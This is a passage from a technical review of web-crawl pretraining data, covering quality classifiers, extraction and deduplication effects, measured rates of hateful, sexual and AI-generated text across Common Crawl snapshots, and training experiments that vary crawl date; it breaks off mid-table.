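NVIDIA's aim was to lose less text than DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, which discard around 90%. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, used DCLM's classifier and two of their own, which they had trained in the same way as FineWeb-Edu's but on ratings by other language models. The procedure for English pages from 99 snapshots was as follows:

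1. Each classifier ranks all documents and divides them into 20 buckets of equal size, from 0 (worst) to 19 (best).
2. A document's final score is the highest of its three bucket numbers.
3. The team tests each bucket by adding its text to the training of a partly trained model, and groups the 20 buckets into five bands according to the results.

A page's final score is the highest bucket any of the three classifiers gives it, so one high rating is enough for a high score. If the classifiers put the pruning article in buckets 16, 11 and 9, its final score is 16.

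The size of the bands roughly indicates how much the classifiers agree. If they always agreed, each bucket would keep its original 5% of documents. If their scores were unrelated, the best bucket would grow to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%, because each page would have three independent chances to reach it.

| Band | Buckets | Actual share of tokens | Share if scores always agreed | Share if scores were unrelated |
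|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 12.6% | 5% | 14.3% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 11.5% | 5% | 12.8% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 46.2% | 30% | 51.3% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 20.4% | 25% | 17.3% |
| Low | 0–6 | 9.2% | 35% | 4.3% |

The actual shares are much closer to the last column. The comparison isn't exact, because the actual shares are measured in tokens and the last two columns in documents. If pages with high scores tend to be long, the classifiers agree more than they appear to in the table.

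### How far the classifiers disagree

Su and colleagues also compared DCLM's classifier with FineWeb-Edu's on a snapshot from 2021. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10.1% were rated that way by both. DCLM's classifier accepted 22% of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's accepted. In a larger test by the same team, DCLM's classifier accepted 11% of all text, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce.

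*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* finds a rank correlation of −0.46 between the scores of DCLM's quality classifier and one from NVIDIA, across about 462,000 pages from a 2024 snapshot. But many of these pages were not in English, and NVIDIA's classifier, unlike DCLM's, scores non-English text lower than English. Among the English pages alone, the correlation may well be positive.

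The classifiers disagree, and none is clearly right. Reflection checked the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers against three sets of quality judgments. The first two rows show how often a classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, so chance is 0.5. The last row is a rank correlation, where chance is 0.

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web pages, judged by a language model | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
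| Hand-picked difficult pages | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages by a language model | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Reflection's classifier had a large advantage in the first test because it was trained on labels from the same judge. The second test deliberately includes awkward cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects, which a filter for school-level content might reject by design. Still, both public classifiers did little better than chance on this test, so neither seems to measure general quality.

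Some newer projects use several quality cutoffs instead of one. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a pipeline that sorts documents into five quality bands, with separate thresholds for prose, code, mathematics and other kinds of content. Reflection likewise uses separate filters for technical pages and general English text.

### Quality by snapshot

RedPajama-V2, a collection of 84 snapshots, may be the most suitable public data for following quality over time. Its builders left most of the filtering to users. According to Penedo and colleagues, the builders processed the text with CCNet and attached more than 40 quality signals, including values for the rules behind C4, MassiveText and RefinedWeb, and labels for exact and near duplicates. A researcher could pick one rule, such as FineWeb's limit on short lines, and count how many pages pass it in each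 snapshot.

The thresholds would have to stay the same for every snapshot. If someone divides each snapshot into three equal perplexity bands, the best band always holds a third of the pages, even if all the pages get worse.

In the clearest comparison by date, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb's tokens rated as educational by FineWeb-Edu's classifier was 1.4 percentage points higher from 2022 on than before. The same classifier rated both periods, but it was trained only on pages from a 2024 snapshot, so it may recognise recent educational writing more easily than older writing. The crawler's choice of websites could also explain part of the rise. *Host-Aware Web Crawling* finds that roughly half of the variation in quality scores lies between hosts, so the average can change when the mix of hosts does, even if each site's quality stays the same.

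Removing duplicates across snapshots can make old snapshots look much worse than they were. An early version of FineWeb removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, working from newest to oldest. Only 4 trillion tokens remained, and the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. In the late 2013 snapshot, the 31 billion remaining tokens contained more advertising and keyword lists than the removed text. The better pages had presumably stayed online, so newer snapshots already contained them. FineWeb's final version removes near copies only within each snapshot.

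In the same experiment, the 2013 snapshot had about 490 billion tokens after basic filtering, and at most 200 billion (41%) would remain after removing near copies within it. The average for all 96 snapshots was 56%, so the 2013 snapshot contained more repetition than average. However, it dates from the years when Common Crawl relied on blekko's list of addresses, which makes it a poor starting point for a trend.

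*Host-Aware Web Crawling* estimates how many good pages the crawler missed in six snapshots between 2021 and 2024. For each site, it multiplies the number of known but unfetched addresses by the share of fetched pages that pass GneissWeb's quality filter. On sites that score well but are thinly covered, the crawler missed an estimated 20 to 38 million good pages per snapshot, with no clear trend. In all six snapshots, it covered sites with many good pages no more fully than other sites.

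For the early 2024 snapshot, the estimate for all sites is 58 million missed pages, 23% of them under .uk. This may be partly because the faulty exclusion list had kept out co.uk and org.uk until about four months earlier.

The share of pages with GneissWeb's quality label would be easy to calculate for each snapshot, but changes in it would be hard to interpret. Common Crawl produced the label with a Bloom filter from IBM, a compressed list of good pages that a program can check other pages against. IBM selected the good pages from FineWeb, an English corpus. The share would therefore fall if a snapshot contained less English, and probably also in snapshots newer than IBM's list.

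### When the extractor changes

Changing the text extractor alone can shift quality figures by about as much as FineWeb-Edu's share rose. Su and colleagues ran two extractors on the same 13 snapshots and counted the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated 3 or higher.

| Extractor | Surface rules | All tokens | High-scoring tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura | Yes | 994 billion | 80 billion | 8.0% |
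| jusText | Yes | 1,380 billion | 104 billion | 7.5% |
| jusText | No | 1,804 billion | 127 billion | 7.0% |

The method in the last row has the lowest share of high-scoring text but yields over 50% more of it in total than the method in the first row. Someone who used the last method for old snapshots and the first for new ones would report that the high-scoring share had risen from 7.0% to 8.0%, even if the pages were identical. The surface rules also removed 18% of the text that the classifier scored highly.

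One can separate the two causes by running the old extractor on the new pages. Suppose an old snapshot scores 7.0% with the old extractor and a new snapshot scores 9.0% with the new one. If the new snapshot scores 7.8% with the old extractor, the pages account for 0.8 points of the rise and the extractor for 1.2. This works with the WARC files, but not with a corpus that stores only the extracted text.

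### Hateful and sexual content

A page can be fluent and informative and still be hateful, so quality scores are a poor substitute for measuring harmful content. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) measured harmful content directly, using a random 1% of the files in the November/December 2020 snapshot. Filtering these files by language left 5.8 million pages.

The study compared two trained detectors and a word list for identifying hate speech. DELIMIT is a neural network trained on social media posts, and HateSonar is a simpler statistical model trained on text from Twitter and web forums. For sexual content, the study used only a list of words and phrases from adult websites. It also used perplexity to divide the pages into three equal groups.

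| Measure | All pages | Most like Wikipedia | Least like Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |
| Hate speech, HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| At least 3 hateful terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| At least 1 sexual term | 2.36% | 1.81% | 3.97% |
| At least 3 sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |
| At least 10 sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |

Using perplexity to keep only text that resembles Wikipedia would remove most of the pornography but little of the hate speech. Pages with ten or more sexual terms are about 25 times as common in the worst-scoring third as in the best, whereas DELIMIT detected hate speech slightly more often in the best third.

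The two detectors flagged similar shares of pages, but often different pages, so their rates don't confirm each other. The pages HateSonar flagged included debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories about race. Many of those DELIMIT flagged were adult pages that mention violence against particular ethnic groups. If the two flagged no pages in common, 9.3% of the sample would be flagged by at least one. The word list's rate also depends heavily on how many hateful terms a page must contain to count, since 17.8% of pages contain at least one but only 1.2% contain ten.

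False positives could also account for much of the total. If DELIMIT flags 80% of hateful pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true rate is about 5.4%, but if it wrongly flags 4% of the others, the true rate is only 1.6%. Errors of that size are quite possible because DELIMIT was trained on short posts and then applied to whole web pages. Luccioni and Viviano looked at samples of the flagged pages but don't report an error rate.

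No one seems to have repeated this count on a recent raw snapshot. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites an audit that classified 155 million of a billion Common Crawl URLs as sensitive. That category follows European data protection law and covers subjects such as health, religion and political opinion, so most of those pages may not be harmful.

Two rough estimates of sexual content from filtered corpora are in the same range as Luccioni and Viviano's. Going by Dodge and colleagues' clusters, the largely sexual pages that C4's blocklist removed made up about 2.4% of documents from April 2019. In WebOrganizer's corpus, which ends in 2022, adult content makes up 1.1% of tokens. Both were measured after other filtering and use different definitions, so the lower second figure isn't evidence of a decline.

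FineWeb can't provide a newer rate for sexual content in the raw snapshots because its pipeline removes known adult sites before extracting text. A new estimate would require running the same detectors on the WARC files from 2020 and 2026 and checking a few hundred pages from each year by hand.

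## AI-generated text across snapshots

Two teams have measured AI-generated text in dozens of snapshots, but no one has yet published a snapshot-by-snapshot series for registers, topics or quality scores. AI-generated here means that a language model wrote or substantially edited the text. Both teams found very little of it before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a steep rise since, but one estimates its share in the summer of 2026 at 10% and the other at 24%.

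The lower figure comes from Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, for which Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

Visokay and colleagues based the higher figure on 5.1 million pages in all languages. They estimate that 23.6% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained AI-generated text (95% interval: 22.9% to 24.4%). They also estimate that the share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

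The two teams disagree by more than the difference between these totals, because Pew counted only English pages, and Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text in English.

| Group of pages | Pew, 2026 samples | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 10% (July) | 32.8% |
| English and another language | | 20.2% |
| No English | | 17.0% |
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
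| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In both studies, .com pages have about twice as much AI text as .org pages and several times as much as .edu and .gov pages. Pew flagged only about five of 669 .gov pages, so its .gov figure is too imprecise to show a trend.

Visokay and colleagues also found more AI text on less prominent websites. It appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier of their link ranking and 27.5% of pages in the lowest. It also appeared on 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more, about twice the share for shorter pages. Since the longer pages hold most of the text, AI-generated text probably makes up a larger share of tokens than of pages.

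### How the detector works and how often it errs

Both teams used Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. This small language model scores text from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI). According to *EditLens* (2025), the paper behind it, the developers had language models edit human-written texts, measured how much each text changed, and trained the detector to predict that amount from the edited version alone. Users choose the score above which a page counts as AI-generated.

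Such a detector wrongly flags some human pages (false positives) and misses some AI pages. Visokay and colleagues measured the false positives on 30 snapshots from before 2022, assuming that almost no one was publishing AI text yet. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages. To measure the misses, they ran the detector on collections of text known to come from language models, excluding any that overlapped with its training data. It caught 72.5% of the fully AI-generated English texts.

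The table shows what these two rates would do to a sample of 1,000 pages.

| True AI pages | Caught | Missed | Human pages wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (4%) | 29 | 11 | 43 | 72 (7.2%) |
| 200 (20%) | 145 | 55 | 36 | 181 (18.1%) |
| 400 (40%) | 290 | 110 | 27 | 317 (31.7%) |

When AI text is rare, most flags are false and the raw count is too high. At these error rates, false flags and misses cancel out when about 14% of pages are AI-generated. Above that share, misses outnumber false flags and the raw count is too low. An uncorrected series would therefore start too high and end too low, understating the rise.

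The formula given earlier for register classifiers corrects for both errors. It subtracts the false-positive rate from both the flagged share and the detection rate, then divides the first result by the second. For the second row, this gives (0.181 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045) = 20%.

The correction matters most for pages that combine English with another language. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022, though hardly any of these can have been AI-generated. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector.

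Visokay and colleagues use a statistical model that estimates false-positive rates by language, length, top-level domain and link tier, rather than applying the formula once to the whole sample. The model lets the detector's error rates shift once after 2021. Its estimates can also depart from the benchmark results if the web pages support different values, as they did here. For English pages, the reported difference between detection rate and false-positive rate reaches 0.97, so the fitted detection rate before 2022 must be at least 97%. The shift they report for later years would lower that to about 93%. If the detection rate were the benchmark's 72.5% instead, the same flags would imply an AI share roughly 30% higher.

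### Why one study finds 10% and the other 24%

The two studies probably differ most in which pages they count. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of captures, while Pew mentions no minimum length in describing its sample. Login pages and lists of links contain little AI writing, so including them lowers the AI share. Combining their figures for English-only and bilingual pages, Visokay and colleagues' AI share is about 28% for all pages with some English. If short pages are as common in English as elsewhere and contain no AI text, the share of all English captures would be about 16%, which removes two thirds of the gap to Pew's 10%.

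Visokay and colleagues made a similar comparison, estimating that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English captures without text extraction. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's figure, but Pew's figure is 10%, which leaves a gap of at least three percentage points unexplained.

Text extraction may account for some of them. Pew used the WET files, which keep menus, headers and footers, while Visokay and colleagues used the extractor Trafilatura to isolate the main text. If a menu and a legal notice written by people surround an AI-written product description, the page may get a lower score. Pangram trained the detector on texts of at most 1,024 tokens, about 770 words. If the software cuts off longer pages at that point, a long menu may also leave little room for the article.

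The thresholds differ too. Pew counted any page scoring 0.2 or more, because that made the totals similar to those from Pangram 3.3, the company's commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues set their English threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human-written test texts. The threshold this method gives depends heavily on the texts used. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of AI ideas in long-form writing, needed a threshold of 0.828 to get the same 1% on its own 80,000 human documents. Pew's combination of text and threshold seems to have been stricter, and a stricter setting also misses more AI text. Pew's flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the other study.

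Weighting explains little of the difference between the two studies' results, because both estimate a share of pages. Pew drew pages at random, each with the same chance of selection. Visokay and colleagues took more pages from prominent websites to study those sites separately, then weighted the results to match the snapshot.

The correction for detector error also seems to explain little, even though only Visokay and colleagues made one. Assuming a false-positive rate of 1%, the correction would change Pew's 10% to 12.6% with a detection rate of 72.5%, or to 9.8% with a detection rate of 93%.

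The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Pew's 10% is the better estimate of how much of a raw English snapshot contains recognisable AI writing, though it may be low. The estimate by Visokay and colleagues is more relevant to training because corpus builders, like them, extract the main text and drop very short pages. Neither figure describes a finished corpus, since quality filters may favour or penalise AI text.

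### More AI text on the same kinds of site, or a different mix of sites

The snapshots have shifted towards less prominent websites, which have more AI text. The overall share of AI text could therefore have risen even if the share within each tier had stayed the same. Visokay and colleagues separated the two effects for December 2021 to August 2026, when the overall share rose by 21.7 percentage points. They used the split described earlier for registers, with tiers in place of websites. For each tier, one part is the increase in its share of AI text multiplied by its average share of pages, and the other is the change in its share of pages multiplied by its average share of AI text.

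The two lowest tiers held an average of 65.4% of pages over the two dates. The AI-generated share of their pages rose by 24.0 points, which contributed 0.654 × 24.0 = 15.7 points to the overall change. These tiers also grew from about 60% to 70.5% of all pages. Because an average of about 14% of their pages were AI-generated, this growth contributed another 1.4 points. The figures for the four higher tiers can be calculated from the published totals.

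| Tiers | More AI text within the tiers | Changed share of pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lowest | 15.7 | 1.4 | 17.1 |
| Four higher | 5.5 | −0.9 | 4.6 |
| All | 21.2 | 0.5 | 21.7 |

When one group's share of pages grows, the other's shrinks by the same amount, so the two effects largely cancel. The shift towards less prominent websites accounts for only about half a point of the 21.7-point rise. Even if the crawler caused all of that shift, the shift can't have produced the rise.

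It could still have contributed within tiers. A tier is a range of ranks, and the websites in it change from one snapshot to the next. The 15.7 points therefore combine old websites that started to use AI, new websites that used it from the start, and any change in which sites or pages the crawler picked within the tier. Separating these would require following the same websites over time. Bans on CCBot may also contribute, if the sites that ban it publish less AI text than others in their tier.

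Differences in the language, length and prominence of pages also explain only a small part of the gap between top-level domains. When Visokay and colleagues gave every top-level domain the same mix of these features, the gap between .com and .gov narrowed from 23.6 to 18.9 points. The adjusted .gov figure is uncertain because most combinations of features in that mix don't occur among the .gov pages, so the model had to predict their values.

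### Newly published pages

Other studies report shares of 35% to 50%, but they measure recently published pages. A snapshot also contains older pages, many from before ChatGPT.

| Study | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites new to the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Pew | Pages in the July 2026 snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
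| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 49.9% |

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025. It used one page per host, so a new site with ten pages counts as much as one with ten thousand. The study ran Pangram's commercial detector on each page's longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. Some pages counted as new may be old, because the Archive can first capture a page long after it was published.

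Pew's 35% refers to pages published between the end of 2022 and July 2026. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a sample have a publication date in their code, so the figure is based on at most 1,500 pages. Pages with dates are not a random selection and probably include many news articles and blog posts. If pages without dates were similar, an overall share of 10% would mean that fewer than three in ten pages in the snapshot were published after ChatGPT's release. Alternatively, recent pages without dates may contain less AI text. Pew Research Center therefore treats the 35% as applying only to dated content.

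Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports the highest share of AI-generated text and has the narrowest criteria for including pages. Graphite, a marketing agency, selected 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl. Each had a publication date, at least 100 words and code that identifies it as an article to search engines. The agency averaged the results of three commercial detectors and counted an article as AI-generated if the average indicated that AI had written or assisted with most of it. The share reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Websites that label their articles for search engines may care more than others about search traffic, so they may have more reason to produce articles cheaply with AI.

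The share of AI-generated text in the snapshots can rise even if its share among new articles stays constant, because new pages keep replacing old ones. Suppose that AI text makes up 11% of a snapshot, roughly what Visokay and colleagues report for January 2025, and that new pages replace a quarter of the snapshot every year. If half of the new pages are AI-generated, the share would rise to 21% after one year and 28% after two, which is not far from the measured increase.

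However, this simple model does not explain why the increase sped up. It predicts slower growth each year as the share approaches 50%, but Visokay and colleagues found that growth nearly doubled. Perhaps AI use spread to product pages and company websites, which Graphite doesn't count, later than it spread to articles. People may also have used AI to rewrite existing pages, or the crawler may have fetched new pages at a faster rate. A change in the detector's errors could also explain the faster growth.

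### Objections to the detectors

Critics point out that a detector can flag polished human writing as AI-generated. *Style as a Confound* (2026) studied academic texts by non-native speakers before and after professional editing. With heavier editing, some detectors gave scores closer to those of AI text, while others gave scores further from them. This is a serious problem when judging whether a single author used AI, but it matters less when measuring a trend. Snapshots from before 2022 also contain edited and formulaic prose, and Visokay and colleagues subtract the false positives it causes.

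They also checked whether those early flags were errors by running Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from before 2022. It flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 pages that Open Pangram had flagged.

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about many of the websites it flags. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of AI text, gives an example in which such sites make up 5% of all websites. If a detector finds all of them but also flags 1% of the others, about one in six flagged websites is flagged wrongly. The estimated share of AI-text websites would be about 6%, which is only slightly too high and could be corrected.

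Texts that people and AI wrote together are harder to classify, since people may use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes. In tests by *SnapJudge* (2026), Open Pangram detected 59% to 76% of texts that AI had substantially edited or rewritten, but only 6% to 13% of lightly polished ones. Similarly, a three-category classifier in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) recognised 89% of AI-generated texts but 63% of AI-edited ones, and labelled most of the remaining edited texts as human writing. The estimates therefore leave out most pages on which someone used a chatbot only to fix the grammar, so the share of pages written with any help from AI must be higher.

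The evidence is much weaker for languages other than English. Both teams used Pangram's *editlens_Llama-3.2-3B*, whose model card lists only English. It detected 36.3% of the non-English AI texts in a multilingual test set. Those texts came from models of around 2023. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that none of the test sets cover. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the AI share for pages without English ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%, depending on the assumptions. Every version of their model that lets the AI share change over time gives a much higher share for English, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

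All four prevalence estimates also involve Pangram's detectors, so agreement among the estimates is less reassuring than it seems. Pew compared Open Pangram with Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages and found that they agreed on 96%. But most pages are human-written and easy to classify, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. If both detectors flagged the same share of pages, they agreed on about half of the pages that at least one flagged. Pangram's detectors may also make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram had missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram had caught.

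As an independent check on English pages, Visokay and colleagues added Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. In recent snapshots, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, and its performance on web pages was close to chance according to the fitted model. Their estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

*DeGenTWeb* got better results from the Binoculars detector by classifying whole websites. It keeps only pages with enough continuous prose, scores 15 of them per site, and trains a simple classifier on the spread of the scores. In tests, it wrongly flagged 0.12% of sites from 2014 and missed about 2% of AI-written sites. It found that the share of sites consisting mostly of AI text, in a sample of 117,069 from Common Crawl, rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. These are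 shares of sites, not pages, and they exclude sites with fewer than 15 suitable pages. A different detector and method also found a steep rise. *DeGenTWeb* describes its figures as lower bounds because Binoculars often misses text from the newest models.

Word counts show the same trend without relying on an AI detector. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 and 11.2 in 2026. Phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency, but most of the increase came by early 2024, and they became slightly less frequent in 2026. Newer models may use these words less, so a fixed word list is a poor measure of the exact share of AI-generated text.

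The most difficult objection is that, after 2021, a detector may flag more pages either because there is more AI text or because it has started to mistake more human writing for AI text, for example because people have picked up the style of chatbots. It is impossible to tell which from the flags alone. Visokay and colleagues assume that the error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Across 15 versions of the model that keep this assumption, the August 2026 estimate ranges from 22.3% to 24.2%. A version with no change in the error rates gives 27.7% but fits the data much worse.

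A pilot on part of the data instead allowed the false-positive rate to drift gradually. It gave estimates between 9% and 22%, depending on how fast the rate could drift, and the data did not favour either assumption. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore understates the uncertainty. The drift would have to be very large to explain the whole rise, which the word counts and the results for whole websites make unlikely, but it could explain part of the recent acceleration. Measuring the false-positive rate on a large sample of web pages from 2025 and 2026 known to have been written without AI would help to settle how much.

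## Training experiments that change the crawl date

Changes in the text of the snapshots matter to a developer only if they change the trained model. Developers can test this directly by training models that differ only in the crawl date of their web text and giving them the same tests. Even then, a difference between two models may come from the crawler or the processing rather than from the web itself.

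### One model for each snapshot

The broadest experiment of this kind comes from the makers of FineWeb. In a long blog post, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, they report noticing during their filter tests that some snapshots trained better models than others. They then tested all 96 snapshots separately:

1. They took one snapshot's English text after basic filtering and the removal of near copies within that snapshot.
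2. They drew two random samples of 27 billion tokens and trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on each.
3. They gave both models a set of multiple-choice tests, such as HellaSwag (choosing the likely next sentence), ARC (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and averaged the results.
4. They averaged these scores over the last three saved versions of both models, which gives six values per snapshot.

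This took 192 models and more than 60,000 hours of computing on H100 processors. Models trained on some snapshots scored far worse than others, and those trained on the last few snapshots scored well. The team shows the scores in a chart but doesn't give the size of the gap in the text. In its 2024 dataset card, Hugging Face recommends three recent snapshots, CC-MAIN-2023-50, 2024-10 and 2024-18, for training on less than 550 billion tokens. That limit presumably reflects the amount of text available, since the three snapshots totaled 551 billion tokens at the time.

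When FineWeb came out, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf wrote that models trained on snapshots from 2022 and 2023 performed worse. He blamed Common Crawl for leaving out more sites with adult content, according to the posts collected in Scrapbox's *FineWeb*. This explanation seems doubtful, because FineWeb's pipeline begins by removing known adult sites, so most of those pages would have been removed anyway. The later blog post doesn't repeat it. By then the team had looked at changes in the most common web addresses and at leaked test questions, but had found no conclusive explanation.

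Two documented errors fit the dates better.

| Error | Snapshots affected |
|---|---|
| FineWeb's software removed the wrong documents as duplicates | 2021-49 to 2023-40 |
| Common Crawl's faulty list excluded co.uk, com.br and other suffixes | 2022-40 to 2023-40 |

The FineWeb team explained the first error in its answer to kimcando in *Regarding to the newly updated indexes(writen as deduplication issues)*. The software had mixed up files between two steps, so it removed the right number of documents but not the duplicates it had identified. In May 2024 the team reprocessed the 11 affected snapshots, which include every snapshot from 2022 and all but the last from 2023, and told users to expect a small improvement.

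Both errors last appeared in CC-MAIN-2023-40. The next snapshot, CC-MAIN-2023-50, is free of them and is also the earliest of the three that the company recommends. This timing doesn't prove that the errors lowered the scores, and it is unclear whether the 192 models were trained on text processed before or after the repair. But anyone attributing a jump in late 2023 to a change in the web would first have to rule out the errors.

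The recommended snapshots were incomplete because the pipeline had skipped some documents from 2024, according to the changelog in a later version of the card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*. The correction in January 2025 increased CC-MAIN-2024-10 from 157 to 213 billion tokens, so about a quarter of its text had been missing. If the missing documents were a random selection, their absence would hardly affect the scores.

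Chance also widens the gap between the best and the worst snapshot. Among 96 equally good snapshots, the highest and lowest scores would typically lie about five standard deviations apart. If the standard deviation of the random error in a snapshot's average were 0.3 points, the gap would be about 1.5 points. For comparison, FineWeb's three custom filters together improved the score by only about 1%, according to Penedo and colleagues. The six values per snapshot come from only two runs, so they are weaker evidence than six separate runs would be. Still, chance alone would be unlikely to put several good snapshots in a row at the end.

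Leaked test questions are harder to rule out. The tests appeared between 2018 and 2020, so a 2024 snapshot can contain them but a 2013 snapshot can't. The team found no clear sign that leaks explain the pattern, but a model might also benefit from quizzes in the same format, which a search for copied questions would miss.

### Phrases typical of AI writing

Hugging Face wondered whether AI-generated text had helped the latest snapshots, so it counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry", "certainly!" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until CC-MAIN-2023-14, from spring 2023, and then rose steeply. Some of the snapshots with the most AI phrases therefore also produced some of the best models. The team concluded only that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm in small training runs, and left open whether the same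 was true of much larger ones.

The correlation isn't enough to conclude that AI text helped. The phrases became common only once, so the comparison is between one earlier period and one later period of about five snapshots. Other things changed in the same period, including the end of both errors. The timing also doesn't match closely, because the phrases started spreading quickly in mid-2023, while the recommended snapshots start at the end of that year.

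The growth rate estimated by Visokay and colleagues implies that only about 7% of pages in early 2024 contained AI text, so those pages would have had to be much better for training than ordinary ones to produce a clear rise in the average. The phrases are also an imperfect guide to AI writing, since a journalist writing about chatbots may quote "as a large language model".

An experiment could separate these causes by training two models on pages from a single recent snapshot. One model would train on a random sample of the pages. The other would train on the same sample, but with every page that a detector flags as AI-generated replaced by an unflagged page of similar length, topic and format. Both training sets would then have the same crawl date, crawler settings and processing.

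### Why removing more duplicates made the text worse

FineWeb's early attempt to remove near copies covered all snapshots, from the newest to the oldest. Training runs confirmed that the text it kept in an old snapshot was worse than the text it removed. The method, MinHash, treats a document as a set of five-word sequences. Each of 112 functions turns every sequence into a number, and the program keeps the smallest number from each function. If a fraction s of the distinct sequences in two documents appears in both, each function has probability s of giving both documents the same smallest number.

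The program sorts the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The program has a 56% chance of identifying two documents as copies if they share 70% of their sequences, a 92% chance if they share 80% and a 98.8% chance if they share 85%. It then keeps one document at random from each cluster of copies.

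Penedo and colleagues tested the effect on models in four stages:

1. They trained a model on 350 billion of the 4 trillion tokens that the early attempt had left. It was hardly better than one trained on the text with all its copies, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb, an older corpus.
2. They divided the late 2013 snapshot into the text that the early attempt had kept and the 460 billion tokens it had removed. Removing copies within the second part left 171 billion tokens. A model trained on those did better than one trained on the kept text.
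3. They removed copies only within each snapshot, as in the final version. A model trained on a sample of the resulting 20 trillion tokens matched RefinedWeb.
4. They tried other ways to remove copies across snapshots from these 20 trillion tokens. Keeping one document per web address left 5.6 trillion, and keeping one copy of each line left 4.4 trillion. Every variant trained a worse model.

For example, ten snapshots might each contain the same 80 good pages, plus 20 junk pages found in no other snapshot.

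| Where the program looks for copies | Good pages left | Junk pages left | Share of good pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each snapshot | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Across all snapshots | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| Across all snapshots: newest one | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Across all snapshots: nine older ones | 0 | 180 | 0% |

The program removes repeated captures without checking their quality. This removes extra copies of the good pages, so junk makes up a larger share of what is left. In reality the effect is less extreme, but the team told kimcando that the text left in the oldest snapshot was mostly nonsense or oddly formatted.

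The team suspects that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies. A page that recurs about once per snapshot may be better than average, since its owner has kept it online and the crawler has kept returning to it. The 2013 experiment supports this explanation, but it is still a hypothesis.

The finding may not hold for large training runs. A sample of 350 billion tokens is 1.75% of the 20 trillion, so a page that is in all 96 snapshots would appear in the sample fewer than two times on average. A developer who trained on the whole corpus would use that page 96 times. At some point, the harm from repetition could outweigh the benefit of having more good pages.

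### Older and newer versions of C4

FineWeb's tests mostly concern general knowledge and reasoning, which change little from year to year. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) instead used test examples dated by year. They rebuilt C4 with text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. They then trained each model further (fine-tuning) on examples from a particular task and year, and tested it on examples from every available year.

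The table shows the average number of points lost, on each task's own scale, for each year between the training text and the test. The first column of figures gives the loss when the date of the web text changes, and the second gives the loss when the date of the fine-tuning examples changes.

| Task | Loss per year, web text | Loss per year, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the publisher of a news article | 0.59 | 5.63 |
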